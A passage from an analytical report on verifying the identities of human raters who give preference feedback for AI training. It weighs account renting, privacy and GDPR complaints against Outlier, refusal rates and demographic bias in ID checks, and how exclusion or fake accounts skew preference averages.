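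### Letting the owner take the account back

A data vendor could adapt Idena's deposit to make buyers distrust sellers. It could hold back 20% of a rater's pay and release it only to the verified person, after a new face check. At $15 an hour, the vendor would be holding $300 after 100 hours, and a buyer would have to trust the seller not to collect it. If buyers expected half of all sellers to reclaim their accounts, they would pay at most half of what an account was worth to them.

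Honest raters would wait longer for a fifth of their income, a serious hardship for people who live from week to week. The deposit also doesn't prevent renting, since the owner can collect the $300 and share it as agreed. Owners can reclaim only the accounts they know about. Idena added warnings to its puzzle pages for participants who were working for operators, but the warnings had little effect. Ohlhaver and colleagues suggest that some people couldn't read them or had no reason to care, and that operators could easily replace anyone who left. A message from an AI company to a villager who accepted cash for a scan might also have little effect.

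### Holding the owner responsible

A vendor knows the verified owner's legal name and could hold that person liable for renting out the account. To deter an owner who earns $900 from 100 hours of someone else's work, the expected penalty would, on average, have to exceed $900. If the vendor catches one owner in 20, that means a penalty of more than $18,000. A court is unlikely to award that much for a few weeks of ratings, but a permanent ban from several vendors might deter someone who makes a living this way.

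Legal liability is least effective at deterring sales in places where people sell their identities most cheaply. Ohlhaver and colleagues note that the large Idena pools whose location they knew were in Russia, Indonesia and Egypt, where legal action would have been difficult. It would also be unfair to pursue someone who received a bag of rice for an account and never understood the deal. The broker is a better target, but the account isn't in the broker's name.

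Strict enforcement also harms people who have done nothing wrong. According to Yuan, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 (about 11%) succeeded. Most banned users never appealed, so the number of mistaken bans could be much larger. One longtime user in China had expected to be banned for living there, but was banned because the system judged him to be under 18. A paid rater who is banned by mistake can lose a job and any unpaid earnings.

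### Puzzles that a person must keep solving

Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, propose that each account's user must solve a short puzzle in every period to keep the account active. Each puzzle is unique to the account and the period, and its answer expires within seconds, so nobody can prepare answers in advance or use one answer for two accounts. Their initial tests suggest that people find such puzzles easy but current automated systems struggle with them under the time limit.

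If an attacker has m people, and each can solve at most τ puzzles per period, the attacker can keep at most

m × τ

accounts active. Twice as many accounts require twice as many people, period after period. With a one-time check, by contrast, an attacker can pay once and keep the accounts for years.

How much this costs depends on τ, which Maleki and colleagues treat as a constant but which could be large. If each puzzle takes ten seconds and the puzzles for different accounts arrive at different times during an hour, one person could in principle solve 360 an hour. Even at half that speed, a worker paid $2.18 an hour would keep 180 accounts active for about 1.2 cents each. To limit one person to two or three accounts, the platform would have to send everyone's puzzles at the same moment, as Idena did. Honest raters around the world would then have to be at their screens at the same time,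 which would be the middle of the night for some of them.

The scheme also assumes that software almost always fails to solve the puzzles in time. If it solved 5% of them, an attacker with 10,000 accounts could keep 500 active without hiring anyone. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming this gap between people and machines, and they expect platforms to replace puzzles as AI improves. An attacker who starts with more accounts can also keep more of them active, so the puzzles would work better alongside an identity check.

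Even perfect puzzles would not detect a rented account. The scheme ties each answer to an account, not to the person who verified it, so a tasker in Nairobi can solve the puzzles for a Canadian account. The proposal accepts that attackers may hire people and only tries to increase their costs. Solving a puzzle also doesn't prove that a person did the rating, since they can solve it and then copy the next 20 choices from a chatbot. An honest rater who solves one ten-second puzzle an hour loses about 0.3% of their working time, and the interruption may also affect their concentration.

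### Counting groups instead of accounts

Idena partly addressed the problem by changing how it counted votes. When it introduced declared pools in 2021, it gave each pool one vote, regardless of its size. By May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of all accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. People outside any pool held 27% of accounts and 89% of the votes, and they used those votes to change the system's rules.

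A data vendor could let relatives or colleagues register a shared account and tell the developer to count it as one rater. People who now share accounts secretly could then do so legitimately, and the developer would know which ratings might come from the same person. This would be unfair to some groups, because a family of four with four different opinions would count as one rater.

Idena's operators had a reason to declare their pools. A pool needed only one connected computer instead of one for each account, and it still earned rewards for every member. Operators gave up votes, which most of them didn't seem to want, for lower costs. Taskers who want wages might accept a similar bargain, but a gambler or a company that rents accounts to change a ranking would not, because it is paying only for the extra votes.

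## What do raters and users give up in privacy?

The checks that make it hardest to rent out an account are also among the most intrusive. To check whether the verified person is still at the keyboard, a platform needs new images of them and something to compare those images with. How much privacy an honest person loses depends on what the platform collects, who stores it and for how long, and whether anyone can link it to what that person wrote or rated.

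### What each check leaves behind

| Check | What it collects | Who holds it | What it can be linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texted code | A phone number | The platform and the company that sends the code | Accounts elsewhere that use the same number |
| Payment | Name, bank details and often a tax number | The platform and the payment company | Legal identity and income |
| ID and selfie | Images of the document and face, and face measurements | The verification company and often the platform | Legal identity, and other photos of the same face |
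| Background check | Past addresses, criminal and court records | The screening company and the vendor | Much of the person's past |
| World ID | Iris and face images, iris codes | The user's phone holds the images, and outside parties hold the split codes | An earlier enrolment |
| Personhood credential | A different code for each site | The site | The person's activity on that site |

Companies publish limits on how long they keep data from ID checks, but these limits can depend on the client and don't always cover all the data. Under Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), the company destroys its face scans either when the check is complete or within three years of the person's last interaction with Persona, depending on the client's instructions. For Outlier, the client is Scale AI. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) sets a limit of two years after a rater last uses its services,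 for face measurements only. Scale AI keeps ID images, selfies and recordings for as long as it considers necessary, with no stated maximum.

Someone who works on Outlier for four years could therefore have their first face measurements on file for six years. Entrust, whose subsidiary Onfido checks Prolific's participants, starts the retention period on the day a person submits the images. Its *Identity Verification Services Facial Scan and Audio Recording Policy* limits storage to 365 days for face data and three years for photos and videos. However, a panel that asks for regular scans keeps adding new ones, each with its own retention period.

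A check can also bring in information the applicant never submitted. Persona may consult credit bureaus, phone companies, government registries and social media, and may collect a person's previous names, gender and marital status. It doesn't need all of this for every check, and it says it doesn't sell the data or train AI on it.

Raters on Outlier now agree to more data collection than they did two years ago. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), as updated in July 2024, mentioned government ID. The 2025 policy adds selfies and face measurements, both at sign-up and "at regular intervals". It also lets Scale AI give clients a rater's name, location, education and other details from their CV, so those clients may know whose ratings they are using. Scale AI may have started collecting more data, or may only have described its existing practice more fully.

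### What ratings and prompts reveal

Identity records are more sensitive when someone can connect them to feedback. Suppose people belong to two equally large political camps, and in each comparison a person has a 60% chance of preferring the answer closer to their own side. Someone guessing a rater's camp would be right about 73% of the time with nine such comparisons, about 85% with 25, and about 98% with 101. Real choices are less independent than this, and most prompts have nothing to do with politics, but many weak clues can still add up to a good guess. A limit on ratings per account, which protects the model from a single dishonest person, also makes such guesses less reliable.

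A single prompt can directly reveal a user's health or religious beliefs, as when someone asks a chatbot about the side effects of chemotherapy or how to tell their parents they have left their religion. If that conversation leaks from a verified account, it could be linked to the name on the user's passport, whereas an unverified account may link it only to a disposable email address.

Strangers may read these conversations even without a leak. In *Behind the Face of AI* (Clara and B, 2026), two anonymous AI trainers in France describe working through Outlier for a large social media company. They receive real conversations between the company's users and a language model. The conversations are anonymised, but it is hard to remove every detail that could identify the writer, especially when people describe their family, job and illness in the same message.

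Paid raters usually reveal less through their work, because the vendor chooses the tasks and often tells them how to judge the answers. A preference between two sorting algorithms reveals little about a rater's beliefs. Tasks in which raters write personal prompts or judge political answers are more of a concern.

### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, each on behalf of one Outlier worker, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands (noyb, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead.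 The four authorities could reach different conclusions.

Much of the evidence comes from DiPLab, a Paris-based group that studies platform work. Ciraolo (2026) reports in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* that DiPLab accuses Outlier of underpaying workers, tracking them and passing their data to third parties without consent. While the research was under way, Le Bonniec and Casilli described in *AI Workers’ rights litigation* a plan for 30 interviews in 12 EU countries, followed by a technical analysis and then lawsuits. A project meant to support litigation may attract workers with grievances, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common a problem is. The technical findings are easier to verify because a regulator can inspect both the website and Scale AI's records.

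The complaints about identity checks concern the ID images and face videos that workers must give Persona. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays Reuters' reporting, noyb calls the checks invasive and says that Outlier repeats them without explanation and breaks EU rules on biometric data. Repeating the checks may have a legitimate purpose, since an unexpected face scan is one of the few ways to catch someone working on a rented account. But Outlier could explain this to workers without announcing when the next scan will come.

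DiPLab's investigation found up to 19 trackers monitoring people as they worked. Some activity records included keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, enough to reconstruct a video of the whole session. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) lists services linked to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook among the alleged recipients of IP addresses, identifiers and details of the pages workers had open. Session recordings might help a vendor recognise a bot, but telling an advertising network which page a rater is on does not help prevent duplicate accounts. Scale AI's policy gives marketing as the reason for sharing data with such networks. Meta, which owns Facebook, holds 49% of Scale AI and is one of its clients.

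Outlier's third system monitors workers' screens on some projects. Popular AI cites a company notice from August 2026, under which the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. Twenty hours of work on such projects would produce about 1,200 screenshots, any of which could show a private message or another browser tab. Scale AI deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days and video after 90, with exceptions for investigations and other stated cases. It says this tool can't record the webcam, the microphone or any keystrokes that don't appear on the screen.

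Screen monitoring could catch someone copying answers from a chatbot, which an identity check can't do. But the software's findings can lead to a suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image, so a rater could lose work or pay because of a software mistake.

noyb also says that Outlier never answered four workers who wanted to see the data it held on them. They sent their requests over a period of about six months, ending in May 2026. The GDPR normally requires a reply within a month. For someone worried about their face scans, asking Persona instead may not help, because Persona tells people to take such requests to the company that ordered the check.

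According to Rijo, Scale AI told The Register that the allegations are unfounded and inaccurate, and that it discloses its practices and requires contributors to consent to them. It told Reuters that verification and monitoring prevent fraud, keep clients' material confidential and ensure that people are paid correctly. It also said that contributors switch on the screen recorder themselves, and that it doesn't sell their personal data or use it to train clients' models. As of 3 November, no regulator had found any wrongdoing.

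### When identity documents leak

In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers had breached a company that handled its customer support. The attackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of these users had sent in an ID only because they were appealing a decision about their age. The attackers claimed to have far more photos, but Discord rejected the claim as part of an attempt to extort money.

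A few months earlier, the dating-safety app Tea had exposed about 72,000 images, including roughly 13,000 selfies and photo IDs that women had submitted to verify their accounts. Tea had told users that it deleted verification selfies after review, but the exposed images were in an old storage system. Raters can't check whether a company has deleted their images as promised.

A leaked password stops working once its owner changes it. Replacing a leaked passport gives the owner a new passport number, but their name, birth date and face stay the same. The old image may also still be useful to a fraudster, because a service that never checks the issuer's records won't detect that the document has been cancelled.

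A leaked photo or video of someone's face stays useful even longer. Face measurements from one company's software may be useless in another company's system, but a clear photo or video works with any of them. A good liveness check should reject a replayed video, but a thief can still use the leaked images to make a better fake, and strangers can use them to find the person's other photos online.

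These leaks can also weaken the identity checks that produced the records. If more leaked records reach the market, the $12 price of a stolen identity package may fall, and false rater accounts may become cheaper to open.

### Can a rater refuse?

The GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify someone unless one of a few exceptions applies. Explicit consent is an exception, but a company's "legitimate interest" is not. Scale AI gives its legitimate interest in preventing fraud as the legal basis for checking identities, including by face measurements. That could be enough for a name or an address, but face measurements used for identification need an exception as well. Persona says it collects biometric data only with express consent, so Scale AI may be relying on that consent.

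Consent must be freely given, which is hard to establish when raters lose paid work by refusing, as the Kenyan and Philippine decisions on World's tokens suggest. Scale AI's policy allows raters to choose another way to verify their identity "under certain circumstances", which may be its best defence. Consent to the face scan is much easier to defend if every rater has that choice and loses no work by taking it than if only a few have it.

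The law treats screen monitoring differently because a picture of a screen isn't normally biometric data. Scale AI emphasises that workers agree to its practices, but Popular AI points out that the company's notice on screen monitoring explicitly relies on legitimate interests rather than consent. Scale AI must weigh those interests against the worker's rights. A rater who refuses monitoring can stay on Outlier but can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

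In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an exception for biometric checks to EU law as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* quotes the text, which would allow the use of biometric data to confirm someone's identity if the data, or the means needed for the check, is "under the sole control of the data subject". The exception has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

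Even then, the exception might not cover the checks that vendors use now. It would probably cover a phone that compares its owner's face with a record stored only on that phone and sends the platform just the result. It probably wouldn't cover Persona's check, because the company stores and compares the images itself. The exception also seems too narrow for deduplication, because searching everyone's faces to see whether a person has a second account is a different operation from verifying that she matches her passport.

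*Everywhere at Once* objects that workers who control their data may still have no say in whether they are scanned. An employer who never sees a face scan can still require one before each shift, and the worker may have no realistic way to refuse. This seems right, although running the check on the worker's own phone would still remove much of the risk of a leak.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act instead lets companies scan faces if they first explain why and for how long, and obtain a written release. They must destroy the data when they no longer need it or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. The law expressly allows employers to make signing the release a condition of the job, so the pressure that troubles European regulators matters less. How that provision applies to raters is less clear, because vendors usually hire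 them as independent contractors.

The Illinois law is powerful because individuals can sue. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a faulty consent form shown to 1,000 raters could cost between $1 million and $5 million. Persona tries to limit this liability by making US residents give up the right to bring class actions, including over face scans, in its terms. The waiver matters because few people would hire a lawyer to pursue $1,000 alone.

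### Does identification change the answers?

Huang and colleagues warned that people might use a leaderboard differently if they had to log in. The best evidence for this comes from a study outside AI, *The Impact of Anonymity on Responses to Sensitive Questions* (2000). Ong and Weiss gave students an opportunity to cheat and later asked whether they had cheated. About three-quarters of those who had cheated admitted it when their answers were anonymous, but only about a quarter did when the researchers knew who they were and promised confidentiality.

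Most ratings are less embarrassing than a confession of cheating, so the effect on most preference data is probably much smaller. It could still matter for answers about religion, sex or immigration, where a user who had shown a passport might choose the answer they would be comfortable defending in public. The developer would then train its model on the preferences people are willing to reveal. Paid raters may also choose the answer they expect most other raters to choose if they think the vendor's software might flag them.

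Identity checks can also drive people away. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before they could post. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding that it had not meaningfully reduced illegal posts and that some users had moved to foreign sites. People who click a thumbs-up button risk less than people who post in public, but they can also leave a free leaderboard more easily than a national website.

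A developer could measure both effects by asking a random half of its users to verify before they give feedback. It would then compare the two halves' participation rates and preferences, separately for sensitive and neutral prompts. It would need about 1,600 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 45% in how often people choose one kind of answer. That is a small experiment for a company with millions of users, but the company would have to collect identity documents from people who might gain nothing from it.

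### The case for checking, and ways to collect less

Persona argues that the law often requires verification, and that in other cases it reduces scams and misuse. Honest raters benefit too, because when tasks are scarce, someone with 40 accounts takes work from 39 other people. An identity check can also stop a stranger from registering and getting paid in someone else's name. Workers might even share the purpose of the screen images, since a source told Eastern Eye that the software was there to ensure accurate pay.

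Paid raters have less anonymity to lose than product users because a vendor usually needs their name and tax details to pay them. Identity verification mainly requires them to give up face data and a copy of their identity document as well, and a vendor can limit this loss in several ways.

The simplest safeguard is to delete the images as soon as the check is over. Persona already does this by default when a client only wants to know someone's age, although the client can ask it to keep data longer to investigate fraud. For identity checks, the client sets the period, so keeping documents for years is the client's choice rather than a technical necessity. After deletion, a rater who appeals a rejection may have to submit everything again, and a vendor that later discovers a batch of forgeries can't look for others like them. The vendor also has no stored face to compare with the next selfie,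 unless it asks for the passport again or leaves the reference image on the rater's phone.

Another option is for the verification company to tell the vendor only whether the applicant passed. To prevent duplicate accounts, it could also send a code computed as

code = F(k, document number, vendor's name)

where F is a one-way function and k is a secret key that only the verification company holds. The same passport would always produce the same code for that vendor, so the vendor could reject a second account without ever seeing the document. The verification company could delete the images and the document number and keep only k. Someone who stole the vendor's codes couldn't work out the passport numbers by trying them all, because they wouldn't know k. As with any check based on document numbers, a person with two passports would get two codes.

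This design requires more trust in the verification company, which could compute everyone's codes and link a rater's accounts at different vendors. If it also kept the documents, it would be an attractive target for thieves. Persona already offers a reusable identity, Persona Wallet. According to its *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026), Persona, not a client, decides how to use the data from this service. A rater could show their passport once instead of five times, but a single breach could then affect their accounts everywhere. Cryptographers have designed unlinkable credentials that would avoid this, but they aren't yet widely available.

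Vendors can also store ratings and identities separately. The rating database would contain a random number for each rater and their prompts and choices. The payment system would receive only the amount owed to each number. A third system, which few employees could open, would connect the numbers to names. Someone who stole the ratings would have no list of names, and the developer could train its model without receiving one.

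Separate storage doesn't make raters anonymous, because a dishonest employee or someone with a court order could still link the records. It may also do little to reassure raters, since few of Ong and Weiss's students confessed when they were promised only confidentiality. And it doesn't protect a user who types their own name, employer and diagnosis into the prompt.

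## Which honest raters are shut out, and how does that change the data?

Some people refuse an identity check because they don't want to give up the information it requires. Others would accept the check but can't pass it, because they lack a document or phone, the software wrongly rejects them, or the platform doesn't serve their country. The data leave out both groups' preferences, and are biased if these people want different things from a chatbot than the raters who pass.

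### People without an ID, a phone or a bank account

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. Many are too young to be raters. Children made up around half of the people without ID in the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset 2021*, so if that share still holds, about 400 million adults lack ID. In low- and middle-income countries as a whole, 95% of adults have ID. The figure is below 70% in eight African countries, including Mozambique, Tanzania and Uganda (Biometric Update, *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011 World Bank says*). The usual obstacles are the cost of the document and the journey to get it. Women are more likely than men to lack ID, according to Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026).

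Other checks require a mobile phone, a financial account or a digital ID, which more people lack. The World Bank found that 86% of adults own a mobile phone, but in low-income economies only 53% of people aged ten and over do, according to *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU. About 1.3 billion adults have no financial account. A personhood credential based on a digital ID would exclude the 2.9 billion people who have no digital ID that works for remote transactions, according to UN ESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification* (2025).

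These totals overstate how many raters a check would exclude, because a rater has to be online. According to ITU, only 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94% in high-income countries. Most people in low-income countries therefore couldn't vote on a chatbot's answers even if the site required no verification. Preference data already underrepresents them, along with rural people and, to a lesser extent, women.

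A check can exclude people who are online but lack what it requires. A woman who shares her brother's phone can use a chatbot, but a rule of one account per number would count them as one person. Different checks exclude different people. Many adults without a financial account have a phone and an ID, so they could pass an identity check but couldn't receive pay into a bank account. World ID requires neither a document nor a bank account, but the user has to reach an Orb.

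### How often do identity checks refuse genuine people?

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's Login.gov service, tested five commercial identity checks on people with genuine documents. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for 3,991 people across the US and its territories. Participants used their own phones, in their own surroundings, to photograph an ID and take a selfie. They did this for all five products, in random order. The researchers gave each product an animal name to conceal the company behind it.

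To test whether a product treated groups differently, the researchers redrew the sample at random 1,000 times and measured how far the groups' refusal rates varied by chance. They called a product inequitable if any group's rate differed from the product's average by more than that.

| Product | Genuine people refused | Margin, in percentage points | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | None |
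| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | Black people and people with darker skin, refused more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | None |

"None" is less reassuring than it sounds, because Badger could have refused 22% of one group and still passed this test. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 participants, and three products besides Dingo came close to the upper limit for that group.

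The overall rates are also uncertain. Fatima and colleagues left out people who abandoned the study, and those people may have struggled more with the technology. On the other hand, participants never learned whether they had passed, so they couldn't try again as a real applicant might. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) called the results preliminary and listed six companies that a GSA privacy assessment had named as vendors for the study. Persona, which checks raters for Outlier, Mercor and others, was not among them, and its refusal rate could be quite different.

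The refusal rate for honest applicants can exceed 10%, even though NIST lets face comparison software reject only one genuine person in 100, because applicants have to pass every step. If the document test wrongly refuses 10% of genuine applicants, the liveness check 5% and the face comparison 1%, and the errors are independent, about 15% fail at least one step.

More recent tests by the US Department of Homeland Security examined the steps separately. In the face comparison test, 1,632 volunteers tried 16 systems, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that five systems met all the department's strictest goals, but three others refused more than half of genuine matches. In the liveness test, ten of 18 systems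 met the 5% limit on wrongful refusals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

The document test had the worst results, even though the genuine IDs came from only two US states. Four of seven systems refused too many genuine documents. Systems that turn away many honest people don't necessarily stop attackers. One system refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another refused only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes.

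A rater's phone can matter too. In the department's earlier tests, error rates varied significantly with the smartphone, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The newer face comparison test used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. A rater using a cheap phone with a scratched lens would probably do worse than someone using one of these.

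### When a duplicate search finds the wrong person

A duplicate search can be far more likely to refuse honest newcomers from some groups than from others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes searches of a database of about 350,000 people for faces that weren't in it. In one example, East Asian women received false matches about 200 times as often as East European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times that of East European women. In a third, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so large gaps aren't inevitable.

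The make-up of the database explains part of the 200-fold gap. It held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, so each East Asian newcomer had more chances to resemble someone already in it. Dividing by 3.4 still leaves a gap of about 60-fold. The database held fewer West African women than East European women, so the same adjustment widens their gap from 19-fold to roughly 50-fold.

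A data vendor could create the same imbalance by recruiting heavily in one country. In the Homeland Security tests, the typical system was about 11 times as likely to confuse two demographically similar people as two people chosen at random. For example, as a vendor enrols more Kenyan women, it becomes more likely to mistake the next one for a duplicate and refuse her.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that failures to match two photographs of the same person depend strongly on image quality, for instance when a camera underexposes dark skin. An applicant can improve the image by moving to a brighter room. False matches between two different people occur even in excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that the developer trained the software on too few faces from a group, which an applicant can't change.

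### What happens to people who appeal?

Repeated face checks can shut out people who are already working. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in England, lost access to the app in 2021 after the company told him that his selfies didn't match. He brought a discrimination claim with help from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a British regulator, which announced in March 2024 that he had received a financial settlement. Uber denied that automated face checks were the reason he lost access, and said that people review such decisions. Manjang got his account back. Because the case was settled, no tribunal decided whether the software had discriminated.

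Few raters could pursue a case for that long. The contractor in India whose account Outlier suspended had $20 to $30 at stake, far less than a lawyer would charge. Internal appeals are cheaper, but their results are hard to interpret. The 11% success rate of appeals against Claude bans, for example, doesn't show how many mistaken bans Anthropic upheld.

### People in the wrong country, and people who decline

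Someone in Hong Kong can have a valid passport, a good phone and a bank account and still be unable to give feedback on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there. World can't scan irises in places where a regulator has stopped it. When data vendors leave a country, as Remotasks left Kenya, they lose all its raters at once. Some of those raters return through rented accounts, but the developer then attributes their preferences to the wrong country.

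People who decline a check are the hardest group to study, because they leave before the platform learns anything about them. Their preferences probably differ from other users' on some topics. Someone without legal residence may have a passport but be afraid to show it, and may care more than most about how a chatbot answers questions on immigration. Someone who doesn't trust companies with their data may prefer a different answer about surveillance. Both might choose the same answer as everyone else when the request is to fix a spreadsheet formula.

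### How missing people change the average

Suppose that 80% of people favour a certain output 60% of the time, and the other 20% favour it only 20% of the time. The true average is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

Now suppose that half of the smaller group can't verify. Out of every 100 people, 80 from the larger group and ten from the smaller one remain, so the measured average is

(80 × 60% + 10 × 20%) / 90 = 55.6%

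The output looks 3.6 percentage points more popular than it is, even though nobody has cheated. On the Bradley-Terry scale that Arena uses, its lead over an alternative nearly triples, from 0.08 to 0.22.

An error of this size can also reverse a result. If the larger group favoured the output only 55% of the time, the true average would be 48%. But if half of the smaller group were missing, the measured average would be 51.1%, and the developer would train the model towards the less popular answer. Collecting more votes from the same kinds of people would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

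The bias depends on how the two groups' chances of passing compare, and not on how many people fail overall. Let r be the smaller group's pass rate divided by the larger group's. The measured average is then

(0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × r × 20%) / (0.8 + 0.2 × r)

Hedgehog refused more than half of the people it checked. A check that did the same would waste a great deal of honest people's time, but it would leave the average at 52% if it refused both groups equally often. A check that refused 14% of the larger group and 25% of the smaller one would raise the average to 52.8%. The errors in the GSA study would therefore usually cause less bias than a requirement that half of a group can't meet.

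### When do fake accounts do more harm?

Without a check, the developer hears from everyone but also from fake accounts. If fakes cast a share φ of all votes and always favour the output, the measured average is

52% × (1 − φ) + 100% × φ

This reaches 55.6% when φ is about 7.4%. So in this example, a check that removes every fake but excludes half of the smaller group improves the average only if fakes would otherwise cast more than about 7.4% of the votes. This threshold depends on how unequally the check treats the groups.

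| Smaller group's pass rate, compared with the larger group's | Measured average | Share of fake votes that would do equal harm |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 52% | 0% |
| 90% as high | 52.7% | 1.4% |
| Half as high | 55.6% | 7.4% |
| A quarter as high | 57.6% | 11.8% |
| Nobody in the smaller group passes | 60% | 16.7% |

The figures hold only if the check stops every fake, which no real check does. Suppose fakes would cast 10% of the votes on an open site, giving an average of 56.8%. If the check excludes half of the smaller group and lets a third of the fakes through, the average becomes 57.3%. That is further from the true average than the open site's result, even though the developer would have paid for the check and collected people's passports.

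An attacker needs fewer fake votes to skew a smaller dataset. For a new model with 1,000 honest votes, about 80 fake votes would make up 7.4% of the total. At 26 cents for a phone-verified account and one vote per account, they would cost about $21. For a model with a million honest votes, reaching the same share takes about 80,000 fakes. The bias from excluding people is 3.6 points in both cases. A developer should therefore worry more about fakes when a decision depends on a few votes, and more about exclusion when it depends on millions.

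An attacker can also choose a target, such as a gambler who may care about only one ranking. Exclusion affects every question on which the groups disagree. If a developer loses half of its raters from a religious minority, it will misjudge that minority's preferences on many subjects, but the loss will matter little on questions where its members agree with everyone else.

### Accepting more than one kind of check

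The obvious remedy is to let people choose between checks, so that someone without a passport can use a bank account or a visit to an office. This helps because different people lack different things. But an attacker can choose too, so the price of an extra account falls to

min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

where each p is the price of getting past one of the n accepted checks. If a forged ID costs $150 per approved account and a phone check costs 26 cents, a site that accepts either has a price of 26 cents. A person who can pass two checks may also get two accounts, as with multiple issuers of personhood credentials.

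Lower rating limits for people who use the easier check only partly solve this. A forged ID costs $15 per rating if the site allows ten ratings per account, while a phone-verified account costs 26 cents even if the site allows it only one rating.

A good alternative therefore has to take about as much effort to cheat as the main check, even if it takes less money. Fatima and colleagues point out that the alternatives to a selfie and ID check tend to be either less convenient, such as enrolling in person, or easier to cheat, such as giving a name, birth date and social security number. Enrolling in person is the better of these for a rating platform, since someone who wants 450 accounts would have to arrange 450 visits. It still excludes people who live far from an office, who may be the same people who couldn't travel to get an ID.

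A developer could also limit the share of votes that come through the easier check. With a 5% limit, even if all of those votes were fakes favouring the output, the average in the example would be at most 2.4 points above the true 52%, provided the other votes were representative. But the excluded half of the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, so a 5% limit would leave out at least half of those people. Fakes could also fill the 5% before honest people arrived.

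### Human review and help with enrolment

A person can catch some mistakes that software makes, such as refusing an ID because of glare, but reviewing faces is much harder. Grother (2026), a NIST researcher, concludes in the presentation *Face Recognition* that software is now far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially people who are tired, untrained, in a hurry or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group. All of these could apply to a reviewer with a queue of applicants from 50 countries. Grother's examples include Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, whom US police wrongly arrested after face searches.

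Grother thinks people may still do better with twins, and when a small feature such as a scar rules out a match. Those strengths are useful in a duplicate search, which often has to settle whether two similar faces belong to the same person. A reviewer on a live call could also ask two suspected duplicates to appear together, which one person posing as two could not do.

If a check refused 14% of 100,000 genuine applicants, reviewing each refusal for five minutes would take almost 1,200 hours. Attackers would appeal too, and a well-rehearsed attacker may find a sympathetic reviewer easier to get past than the software. If the platform measures reviewers only by how many fakes they stop, they will have little reason to approve an honest person whose case is doubtful.

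Helping people enrol avoids some of these reviews. An app can warn people about poor light before it takes the picture, and a vendor could lend good cameras to a local library or pay the fee for an ID card. Everyone still has to meet the same requirement, so this doesn't weaken the check. But a helper who travels from village to village and enrols people on the helper's own phone could easily keep control of their accounts, as the stories of identity brokers in Indonesia suggest. A vendor could reduce this risk by paying helpers a fixed wage instead of a fee per enrolment, and by making sure each person leaves with control of their own account.

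### Counting the remaining members for more

If half of a group is missing, a developer can count each remaining member twice. In the example, the ten people left in the smaller group would count as 20, and the average would return to 52%.

Reweighting works only if the people who remain resemble those who are missing. Suppose the members who can verify favour the output 30% of the time and those who can't favour it 10% of the time, so that the whole group still averages 20%. The unweighted average of everyone who passes is 56.7%. Reweighting lowers it to 54%, which is still two points too high. People with a passport and a recent phone are often richer and more urban than those without, so some of this error is likely to remain.

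Large weights also make the result depend on very few people. If 200 of 1,000 raters belong to a group and only ten of them can verify, each of those ten would have to count 20 times to restore the group's share. If everyone outside the group can verify, the remaining 810 raters would provide about as much statistical information as 208 equally weighted raters, and two or three unusual raters among the ten could change the result. Reweighting is impossible if nobody from the group can verify.

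The developer also has to know which group each rater belongs to. A vendor may know a rater's country and age, but asking about religion or ethnicity would add to the loss of privacy that made some people decline. If the site accepts what people say without checking, attackers will claim to belong to whichever group has the most weight. One fake account with a weight of 20 does as much damage as 20 fake accounts with a weight of 1.
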